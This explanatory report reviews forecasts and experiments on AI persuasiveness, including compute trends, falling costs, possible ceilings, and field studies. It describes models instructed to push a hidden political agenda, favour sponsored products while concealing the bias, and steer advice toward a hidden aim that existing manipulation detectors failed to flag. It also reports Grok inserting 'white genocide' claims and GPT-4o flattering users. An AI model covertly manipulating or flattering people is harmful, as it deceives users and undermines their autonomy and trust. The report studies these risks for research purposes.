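Another method plots test scores against release dates instead of compute. It requires the same test repeated on models from different dates. Persuasion research has very few such series, and a short one can be misleading. In the last of the 2025 experiments, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 8.6 points and the March 2025 version scored 11.8. A line through these two results rises by 4.9 points a year and reaches 16.7 by March 2026. Replacing the second result with that of Grok 3, which came out in February 2025 and scored 9.1, gives a line that rises by 0.8 points a year and reaches only about 10 by March 2026. The pooled 2026 figure of 13.9 is between the two projections.

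Because there is so little data on persuasion, a forecaster might start by extrapolating a general capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. General tests cover far more models than persuasion experiments do, so their trend is easier to estimate. The forecaster would then convert the projected index into persuasive effect, using models for which both have been measured. This only works if persuasiveness rises with general ability in a stable way.

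Pretraining loss, another general measure, shows how this can fail. It measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss trend in November 2026, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Loss has fallen at both companies, and Kaplan says it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of initial training. But post-training doesn't affect it. The two versions of GPT-4o presumably had the same loss, so a forecaster who knew only the loss would have expected them to be equally persuasive.

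A general index that includes post-trained models avoids that problem, but it has only one score for each model, whichever instructions a campaign gives it. The index can therefore miss the effect of instructions, which was large for GPT-5.

Score trends also stop when a test runs out of room, as tests of spotting cloned voices do once listeners are only guessing.

### How forecasters did on 2025

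Human forecasters can consider things that a fitted line leaves out, such as a new training method or a company's plans. They need a question with a date and a clear way to decide the answer, and the accuracy of their past forecasts helps show how far to trust them. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what had happened by the end of the year.

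| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
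| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the test scores well. Their largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores. Companies may have a similar reason not to report high persuasion scores, so a forecaster has to predict both what a model can do and what its developer will publish.

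They did worse on outcomes outside the tests. Revenue was almost twice what was forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what was forecast. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, which was still far too low.

These errors went in opposite directions, so they don't suggest a simple correction for forecasts of harm. Harm from persuasion or impersonation depends on how many people encounter it, just as revenue depends on how many people buy a product, so a group that predicts test scores accurately may still be badly wrong about harm.

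The participants were not typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Most heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their underestimate of revenue is more striking because so many of them expected rapid progress.

### What experts expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people whose past predictions were unusually accurate). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth survey round, from April and May 2026.

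One survey question was about the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, which the testing organisation METR measures by how long the tasks take a human expert. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that forecasters expected over more than eight months had come in under three weeks.

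The panel's longer-range forecasts are for artificial general intelligence. The panel defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

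These dates can't be used to forecast persuasion. A model can be very persuasive in a 14-minute chat without being able to do an accountant's job, and AI had already outperformed expert persuaders in text while the panel was answering. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked whether AI would make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. About 58% of experts and 37% of the public expected an improvement, but these answers don't measure how easily people expect AI to change their minds.

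### The forecasts about persuasion

The most direct forecast is in AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects predictions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. On June 26, 2026, it gave an 85% chance that "AI achieves superhuman persuasion capabilities" by the first half of the 2030s.

Like Sam Altman's 2023 prediction, the entry doesn't define "superhuman". Forecasters may have had very different thresholds in mind, so the 85% can't be used to estimate how fast persuasive effects will grow.

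OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated several risks, including persuasion, as low, medium, high or critical. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecaster gave a 40% chance that the persuasion rating would rise from medium to high by the end of 2025. Eight people forecasting the same thing on Metaculus, in *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*, also came to 40%, and ten people came to 41% when Metaculus ran the question again in February 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so the question could not be answered.

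The question would have been a weak measure of persuasion even if OpenAI had kept the category. The rating was supposed to describe a model before safeguards, but OpenAI decided what counted as high, so a forecaster could judge the model's ability correctly and still mispredict the rating.

Independent experiments would be a better basis for such questions. However, one contributor to the LessWrong discussion *My brush with superhuman persuasion* argues that any strict benchmark would soon stop measuring what it was meant to, because developers would optimise for it. Their example is a test of how well an AI persuades a judge in a debate against a human. A company could indeed train a model to win that particular debate. But organisers can keep changing the topics and recruiting new participants, and a developer whose model still wins under those conditions has probably made it more persuasive.

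### Where forecasts are missing

Other entries in the AI Digest timeline are closer to impersonation. Forecasters gave a 77% chance that AI voice-actor recordings will be indistinguishable from real ones by 2028, and a 69% chance that AI will be able to quickly generate indistinguishable deepfakes by about the end of 2029. These forecasts also depend on how the fakes are tested, since a cloned voice is harder to notice when listeners aren't looking for a fake.

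The timeline gives a 79% chance that "AI propaganda significantly influences the 2028 presidential election". Without a threshold for "significantly", two people could agree on every fact about the election and still disagree about whether the forecast came true. They would also need some estimate of how people would have voted without the propaganda.

None of the timeline's 123 forecasts is about money lost to AI scams. The closest gives a 25% chance that AI disrupts a major payment system, but that could happen through a technical failure or an attack that deceives nobody. The 2025 survey and the highlights of the expert panel's eighth wave also have no fraud questions. None of the three includes a forecast of how many points an AI conversation will move opinions or how much it will raise donations.

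The 2026 experiments would make such questions possible. For example, forecasters could predict how much further the best AI available at the end of 2027 will move opinions than professional canvassers do, in an experiment with the same ten issues, recruitment and time limits. A second question could use the charity donation test. Someone would have to commit in advance to running each experiment, or the questions could go unanswered, as the OpenAI question did.

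For fraud, forecasters could predict the losses from impersonation scams that a named agency will report for a given year. The agency is likely to publish this figure, although reported losses are incomplete and often don't show whether AI was involved. Forecasters could also predict how often criminals will use AI, which would help them avoid attributing every increase in losses to it.

### Falling costs

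Cost forecasts track the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of achieving a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year, based on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could do it for 0.04 cents, a fall of more than 700-fold.

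If the 13-fold trend held, a task that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year and 0.6 cents in two:

$1 ÷ (13 × 13) = $1 ÷ 169 ≈ $0.006

The trend is an average, and costs fall more slowly as an ability gets older. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate, between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. The table applies each rate for two years.

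| Annual fall in cost | Cost of a $1 task after two years |
|---|---|
| 4.7-fold (ability that AI has had for two years) | 4.5 cents |
| 5-fold | 4 cents |
| 10-fold | 1 cent |
| 13-fold | 0.6 cents |

The slower rates may fit persuasion better, because AI could already hold a persuasive text conversation in 2024. However, all of these estimates come from tests that are easy to score, and nobody seems to have tracked the cost of producing a given change of opinion. To do so, researchers could find the cheapest system each year that shifts people's opinions by, say, 8.6 points, as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o did.

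Prices may also be a misleading measure of the underlying cost. Nils Lehr, in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, points out that investors have allowed AI companies to run at large losses. Some of the fall in prices could therefore come from subsidies, which may not last. Another commenter, Mira, argues that real work also involves retries, checks and human approval, and that the full cost probably falls much more slowly.

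How much cheaper computing helps a persuader also depends on their other costs. In the advertising trial by Chen and colleagues, each conversation cost $3.68, with nearly all the money spent on finding people to talk to and only about 5 cents on computing. Cutting the computing cost 169-fold would lower the total only to about $3.63. Computing is a much larger share of the cost for someone who already has the contacts. The system that imitated one man to his friends cost about 55 cents per conversation, which would fall to about 0.3 cents in two years at the same rate.

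### The open-weight delay

The remaining trend is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. A forecaster can add the usual delay to the date when a closed model first reaches some level of ability. This gives an estimate of when that ability will be available to people whom an AI company would refuse to serve.

In 2025, the best open-weight models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The estimate covers tests of knowledge and science, a combined index, and LMArena, where people choose which of two chatbot replies they prefer. Anyone who can afford to rent more expensive hardware can shorten this lag by running larger open-weight models.

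Suppose the delay for persuasion is also a year. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded experts ended in May 2026, so by about May 2027 someone with a good home computer should be able to run a comparable system. This forecast is weakest in assuming that the delay is the same for persuasion as for these tests. An open-weight model could match a closed one on science questions and still be less persuasive, or be as persuasive and do worse on science questions.

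Extra work on an open-weight model can also remove much of the delay. The small Llama model that matched GPT-4o's August 2024 version with the help of a reward model came out in the summer of 2024, so by release date it was hardly behind at all. But the reward model needed tens of thousands of recorded conversations. The delay for persuasion may therefore depend less on the next open-weight release than on who collects that kind of data.

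## Will persuasive ability level off?

Single messages written by AI may already be nearly as persuasive as they can get. There is no good evidence yet that conversations with AI have reached a limit, although some of the advantages that made them so persuasive are running out.

Persuasive ability could level off because models run out of ways to argue better, or because people reach a point where no argument moves them further. A forecaster needs to know which, because a new training method could overcome a limit on models but not a limit on people.

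The opinion scale also limits how much persuasion can be measured, since someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10 points. This may partly explain why, in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial support was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those whose support was fairly high (the 75th). But the scale doesn't explain why the average effect is no higher than about 14 points, because just over half of the initial opponents still did not support the AI's position after talking to it and so had plenty of room to move up.

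If the limit were how far people can be persuaded, very different persuaders should have similar effects. The human persuaders were similar, with individuals in the same group typically differing by less than a point. But the AI did 4 points better than the best human. Someone who had tested only humans might have wrongly concluded that a text conversation could achieve at most about 10 points.

### Diminishing returns for models

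The simplest argument for levelling off is that scale brings less and less. At the 2025 rate of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 5 points would take about 1,400 times as much compute:

10^(5 ÷ 1.59) ≈ 1,400

However, progress per year need not slow under a log scaling law, even though each extra dollar buys less of it. If compute grows fourfold every year, the law predicts a steady gain of about one point a year, and the 5 points would arrive in a little over five years. But spending cannot keep growing that fast. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on compute, and six years of fourfold growth would take that past $160 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces. Better algorithms could keep improving models after spending growth slows.

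A stronger argument is that models have little left to improve once their messages are coherent. In their 2024 study of static messages, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted an "imminent ceiling" of about 12 points, averaged across issues. Their log curve would pass 12 points at roughly 5 trillion parameters and keep rising, so the case for a ceiling depends on the best models' perfect task-completion scores.

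Later results for static messages fit this prediction. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5, a much larger model, moved British opinions by only 6.9 points in 2025, although the issues and participants were different. But the researchers had not trained any of the 2024 models to persuade, and they warn that the ceiling could be higher for models trained to do so.

Both versions of GPT-4o could write clearly and stay on topic, so coherence can't explain the 3.5-point gap between them in conversation. A model has more to get right in a conversation than in a single message, such as which objection to answer and when to stop.

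### How much a listener can take in

AI's advantage over human experts seems to come largely from making many factual claims, and there must be a limit to how many claims a reader can absorb. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds. Slowing it down to about 12 claims cost it 4.2 points. If the relationship is logarithmic, each doubling of claims is worth about 2.6 points:

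4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.6

Another 2.6 points would then require 74 claims, or one every 11 seconds. This estimate is rough, because the slower AI also kept people waiting for its replies. Still, few people could follow an argument at that pace. The AI also could gain little more from replying faster, since it already replied in under a second.

A shortage of good facts may also limit persuasion. David Rand, who worked on the 2025 experiments, says in Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* that a model asked for enough facts will "eventually" run out of good ones. In one of those experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling GPT-4.5 to rely on information cut its share of accurate claims from 70% to 56%. This lower accuracy would limit persuasion only if listeners noticed it, and they mostly didn't.

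The chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested in November 2025 wrote more than those tested in August (a median of 757 words per conversation, compared with 614) but changed people's views less. Readers may already have been saturated, but the researchers also changed the test between the two rounds, which could explain the difference.

A model could also become more persuasive by making better claims instead of more of them. The coached debaters matched the slowed-down AI with fewer than half as many claims. An AI that made claims as effective as theirs at its usual speed would presumably be more persuasive than any current system. But nobody has shown that an AI can do both, and a debater's few claims may work well because people don't have 30 others to consider.

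### Are people too wary to be persuaded?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than commonly thought. He says they compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them. On this view, greater fluency won't help a persuader much, because people will resist a message that conflicts with their interests or comes from a source they distrust.

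Listeners' failure to notice false claims suggests that this wariness doesn't protect people well against claims they can't check. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. Mercier's account still allows for people to be persuaded by what looks like a good argument, such as a long list of relevant facts. Wariness may therefore limit crude propaganda more than it limits a well-informed chatbot.

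The best evidence that minds are hard to change comes from election campaigns. Political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and estimated an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Nine new experiments of their own also averaged zero. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) adds evidence from commercial advertising, where a 1% increase in spending raises sales by only about 0.1%. It concludes that people update their beliefs when they learn something new, but usually only slightly and briefly.

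Professional campaigns spend billions of dollars and have strong incentives to find methods that work, so an average effect of zero is a serious reason to doubt that AI will transform politics. But that average is for votes in general elections, where most people already know which party they prefer. Many people have never thought much about tuition benefits or a particular tax. The same two political scientists have found in other field experiments that long doorstep conversations can durably reduce prejudice. Kalla also worked on the studies by Chen and colleagues, in which chatbots changed views on immigration and the minimum wage.

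Chatbots that argued for one of two competing candidates also shifted preferences by more than video advertisements are known to, in a study described in heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*. These effects came right after a conversation that people had agreed to have. Campaign experiments measure what happens when a busy person gets a leaflet or a phone call, so a persuader could be very effective in the chatbot study and achieve almost nothing in a campaign experiment.

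### The argument that the fears are overblown

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does. Anyone who wants false stories can already find plenty, and most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets. Using generative AI to make false stories more convincing would therefore have little effect on people who never see them. AI can also improve reliable news, which is much more common. By the paper's calculation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news for misinformation to benefit more overall.

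They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies. They also treat misinformation as something people find and read, but a chatbot can raise a subject itself and answer objections, and a person who asks it for advice isn't looking for propaganda. In 2023 they set aside the possibility of AI forming relationships with people in order to mislead them as "entirely speculative". It is less speculative now, since participants in a week-long experiment trusted an AI posing as a human more than a human partner.

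Simon and Altay (2025) discuss relationships between humans and AI but still think the threat to elections is exaggerated. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues similarly expect most people to keep consuming little political news and lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to produce at scale.

These are good reasons to doubt that more persuasive AI will have large effects on society, but they are not evidence that the ability itself will level off. A chatbot could become twice as persuasive in experiments while most voters continued to ignore it.

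### Will people learn to discount AI?

People might come to distrust anything a machine tells them, much as many now ignore online advertisements. If so, AI could become less persuasive even as its arguments improved. Experiments that label messages as AI-generated offer some evidence, because the label gives people the information they need to discount the message.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and a third group nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to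 2.0, even though nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Older readers, however, responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

Some earlier studies seem to conflict with this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments to be less persuasive when the arguments were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political messages don't necessarily match the messages' effects on them.

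*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that tested labels in conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for a policy. All participants used the same chatbot but saw different notices.

| Notice | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
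| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group knew this, and they changed their minds anyway. A European Union rule that took effect a few days after the experiment requires providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. The result suggests that this disclosure will do little to make AI less persuasive.

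Revealing the chatbot's aim halved the effect. The notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. People who saw the notice argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. This supports Mercier's view that people care about a speaker's motives, provided they know them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the notice reduced the effect, and they warn that people may get used to such notices. A dishonest campaign would also have no reason to display one.

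General distrust of AI may not be enough to keep people from being influenced by it. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a warning about AI sources lowered people's general trust in AI information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article they then read. Correcting the article's claims afterwards did significantly reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) similarly reports that explicit warnings about a chatbot's flattery slightly lowered users' trust in it but had little effect on whether its advice influenced them.

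All these experiments tested a notice or warning at one point in time, so they can't show how years of experience with AI will affect people. But the AI label had no detectable effect on Americans in 2024 or on British people in 2026, when chatbots were much more familiar, so there is no sign yet that people are learning to discount AI.

### Where further gains could come from

Post-training is the best-tested source of further gains, but the results for the strongest models are modest. In 2025, using a reward model to choose among 12 replies had no measurable effect on the companies' own models. Choosing among 20 replies in a later experiment added 0.8 points. This could mean that those models were near a limit, or that their replies were too similar for selection to help much. A developer could instead use the reward model's scores to train the chatbot to write replies it would not otherwise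 produce. Hackenburg and colleagues did not try this, so its potential is unknown.

Training on real outcomes is also untested in these experiments. Claude raised more for Save the Children than canvassers did, using only written instructions. A company that sells through a chatbot could go further by training on which conversations end in a purchase. With a million sales chats a week, it would collect as many conversations as the 2025 reward model used, about 56,000, in under ten hours. The data would be less informative, since a purchase is a yes/no outcome and most customers might not buy, but the company would be training on the behaviour it wanted. That could matter a great deal, because Hackenburg and colleagues found in their petition and donation experiments that information changed attitudes but had no detectable effect on actions. So the limit on changing actions, which is still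 unknown, may differ from the limit on changing opinions.

Long relationships and memory might let persuasive effects build up. A simple calculation shows why this depends on how effects fade. Suppose a monthly conversation adds 10 points each time, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The effect after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and would level off just below 17:

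10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7

But if 2 of the 10 points from each conversation never faded, they would add up to a lasting effect of 24 points after a year. The 2026 follow-up, in which 1.9 points remained after five to ten months, makes a small lasting effect plausible. Both calculations assume that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first, which seems unlikely if the AI has already used its best arguments. The 2026 experiments did not test this assumption, and the chatbot in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues argued only covertly, not as a trusted companion.

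Voice and video may not make AI much more persuasive, since video has only a small advantage over text and speech is slow. In the 2026 experiments, the AI wrote about 1,800 words in a typical conversation. If it spoke for half of a 14-minute call at an ordinary 150 words a minute, it would say only about 1,050. A talking AI might therefore lose some of the advantage that helped it outperform experts. Experiments comparing a spoken AI with the same AI in text would test this.

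AI's persuasive advantage over human experts is well tested, at least in text. It shows that conversation can be more persuasive than the best human persuaders had made it, but it doesn't show how much more persuasive AI can become.

### Telling a plateau from a pause

A few disappointing models would not establish a plateau. If persuasive effects are rising by about one point a year, two models released six months apart should differ by only half a point. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 25,000 people per model, but detecting the 2-point difference expected after two years would take only about 1,600. Researchers would therefore learn more from waiting two years than from running a small test with every release.

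If several generations of models were equally persuasive on the same issues with the same prompts, while continuing to improve at other tasks, that would suggest a plateau. But if effects stayed flat with the old prompt and rose with a new one, the models would still be becoming more persuasive.

If every company's best model were about equally persuasive, within a point of the others, and longer conversations didn't help any of them, it would be more likely that people couldn't be persuaded further. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed opinions on the minimum wage by 6 points more than Grok 4 did, so Grok at least was well short of whatever limit exists.

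Researchers could then try to break the plateau by training a model on measured changes of opinion, giving it varied drafts to choose from, or letting it talk to the same person every week. A sudden gain from any of these would mean progress had only paused. Researchers would also need to test whether these methods increase donations and purchases, because a method that no longer changes opinions might still get people to act.

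## Do experimental effects carry over to ordinary life?

A chatbot can change someone's mind in a 14-minute conversation that the person is paid to have, but people may rarely have such conversations in everyday use. In the best test so far, an everyday assistant that covertly argued about politics for eight weeks had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. Experimental effects seem more likely to carry over to shopping, because customers bring up the subject themselves and a chatbot can steer their choices without most of them noticing.

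### An assistant with a hidden goal

For their eight-week experiment on universal basic income, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service much like ChatGPT, with web search and voice. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants who already used another AI could transfer their preferences from it. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the service for tasks such as planning trips and researching economic data, so that they would be used to it before receiving its arguments about basic income.

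The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. The first group used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of basic income. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation in the final survey. For the first group, the researchers instructed the model to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, then add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally.

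Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects. The assistant still raised it in only about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of that group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Ordinary users might have encountered it even less, since the researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

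The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On the yes/no measure, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95% interval for the covert effect on the opinion scale runs from about zero to 0.069, so a much larger effect is unlikely.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

The models could persuade people. Before the experiment, the researchers had 1,000 paid survey participants talk with one of the two models about basic income or something unrelated. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82. In another test, on the service itself, they paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly argued for the benefits of social media. Compared with a balanced assistant, it moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations.

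People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and on average only about one included an argument against their view of basic income. This low exposure explains only part of the small effect, because the estimated effect was just 0.068 even among people who did get the argument.

The arguments in the covert conversations were also short. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations.

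Timing accounts for some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had a suitable conversation in the 24 hours before that survey, the effect of being in the covert group was 0.099, about three times the overall figure. This comparison is only suggestive, because people's own use of the service determined who was in the subgroup. If the open conversation's effect faded as much in a month as the effects in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14. Any lasting difference between open and covert persuasion, per person reached, might therefore be much smaller than the headline difference. Velez and colleagues had planned a follow-up four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

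It is unclear whether more frequent covert arguments would have persuaded people more. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for such arguments had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect of repetition.

### What the experiment leaves open

A company could instruct its chatbot to argue more often or more forcefully, which would probably persuade more people per conversation but would also be easier to catch. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, where they were obvious to users. Users in the experiment found even the restrained assistant slightly more biased, and they were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it.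 However, they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

The experiment also did not test a more prominent issue. Velez and colleagues would expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a high-profile election, because people's views are firmer. But people would raise such an issue more often during a campaign, which could partly offset the smaller effects.

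Participants used a practical assistant for twelve weeks, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone becomes emotionally attached to a chatbot or relies on it for years. The researchers hadn't trained the models to be more persuasive, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive information. The experiment also doesn't measure the risk of fraud, because a scammer can profit from fooling one person in a thousand, which would barely change an average.

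### When the customer asks for advice

Companies have a commercial incentive to use chatbots for persuasion. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and that they reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. The paper also describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when gently told to favour it. The test doesn't show whether travellers would follow the recommendation.

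In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested customers' behaviour by having 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, believing they would receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked with one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

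| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

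The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Switching from search to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade led people to choose sponsored books more often. Labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Hiding the persuasion weakened it, but people still chose sponsored books about 14 percentage points more often than with the neutral chatbot.

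The persuasive chatbots praised sponsored books and described the others flatly or with warnings. Customers' choices were more strongly associated with the flat descriptions and warnings than with the praise. That could make the bias hard to spot, since a customer would have to notice that the chatbot had undersold a book.

These were low-stakes choices. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 in place of the book they had chosen, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. The rates did not differ significantly between groups, so persuasion apparently hadn't left people with books they valued less. But because most took the dollar, many may not have cared much which book they picked. They might resist persuasion more when choosing a mortgage or a laptop. On the other hand, the software chose the sponsored books at random, and a real advertiser could promote products that suited the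 customer.

Covert persuasion did much better with shoppers than in the basic-income experiment, although the two outcomes aren't directly comparable. The shoppers had asked for a recommendation and were about to act on it. The chatbot did not have to wait for a chance to persuade them or change a political opinion. Laboratory results may therefore be a better guide to shopping than to politics, at least for cheap products that people don't feel strongly about.

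Checking a chatbot's language for manipulation may not reveal how much it influences people. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, such as encouraging people to invest more even when the risk was high. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Scores from four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion did not correspond to how far people's beliefs had moved. Auditors could still compare a chatbot's answers over time to see whether it had started favouring a product or policy, as Velez and colleagues suggest.

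### Influence without an instruction to persuade

A chatbot can also influence people without being told to. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate from 0 to 10 whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Most then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers assigned the model one side, the other side or neither, and never told it to persuade.

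When GPT-4o was assigned no side, it moved opinion 0.37 points towards "not far enough", compared with the control group. It moved opinion 0.96 points when assigned that side, but only 0.38 points the other way when assigned the "too far" side. This may reflect a leaning GPT-4o acquired in training. Frantzi and colleagues also suggest that widely accepted arguments for the "too far" side may be less common. They tested one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

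The model flattered people or avoided challenging them in 98% of the conversations where it had no assigned side. This behaviour was not associated with opinion change in any direction, but people found flattering conversations more pleasant and more persuasive. Users' impressions of how persuasive a chatbot is may therefore not reflect its actual influence.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) covered more topics, with 65 policy proposals on subjects such as taxes and voting rules. In the study, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six models about policy or, in the control group, about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinions shifted less than in experiments where researchers tell the model to persuade.

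The chatbots tended to shift opinions in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls, in which a cross-section of the public reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. This suggests that at least some of the chatbots' influence came from information people would find convincing in a fair discussion. But unlike the chatbots, the polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together. This may be because a one-to-one conversation can provide the information without exposing people to others who disagree.

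The highest figures for unprompted persuasion come from counting the replies that use persuasive techniques. Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one in nearly every chatbot reply, compared with 63.4% of human replies on Reddit. However, their list of techniques includes encouragement and logical argument, so a kind reply to someone with depression would count. They also used AI to play the users, so the study could not measure whether the chatbot replies changed anyone's mind.

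In all these studies, participants discussed either an assigned subject or one from a list. The studies show that a neutral-looking conversation can influence people, but they don't measure how often people have such conversations.

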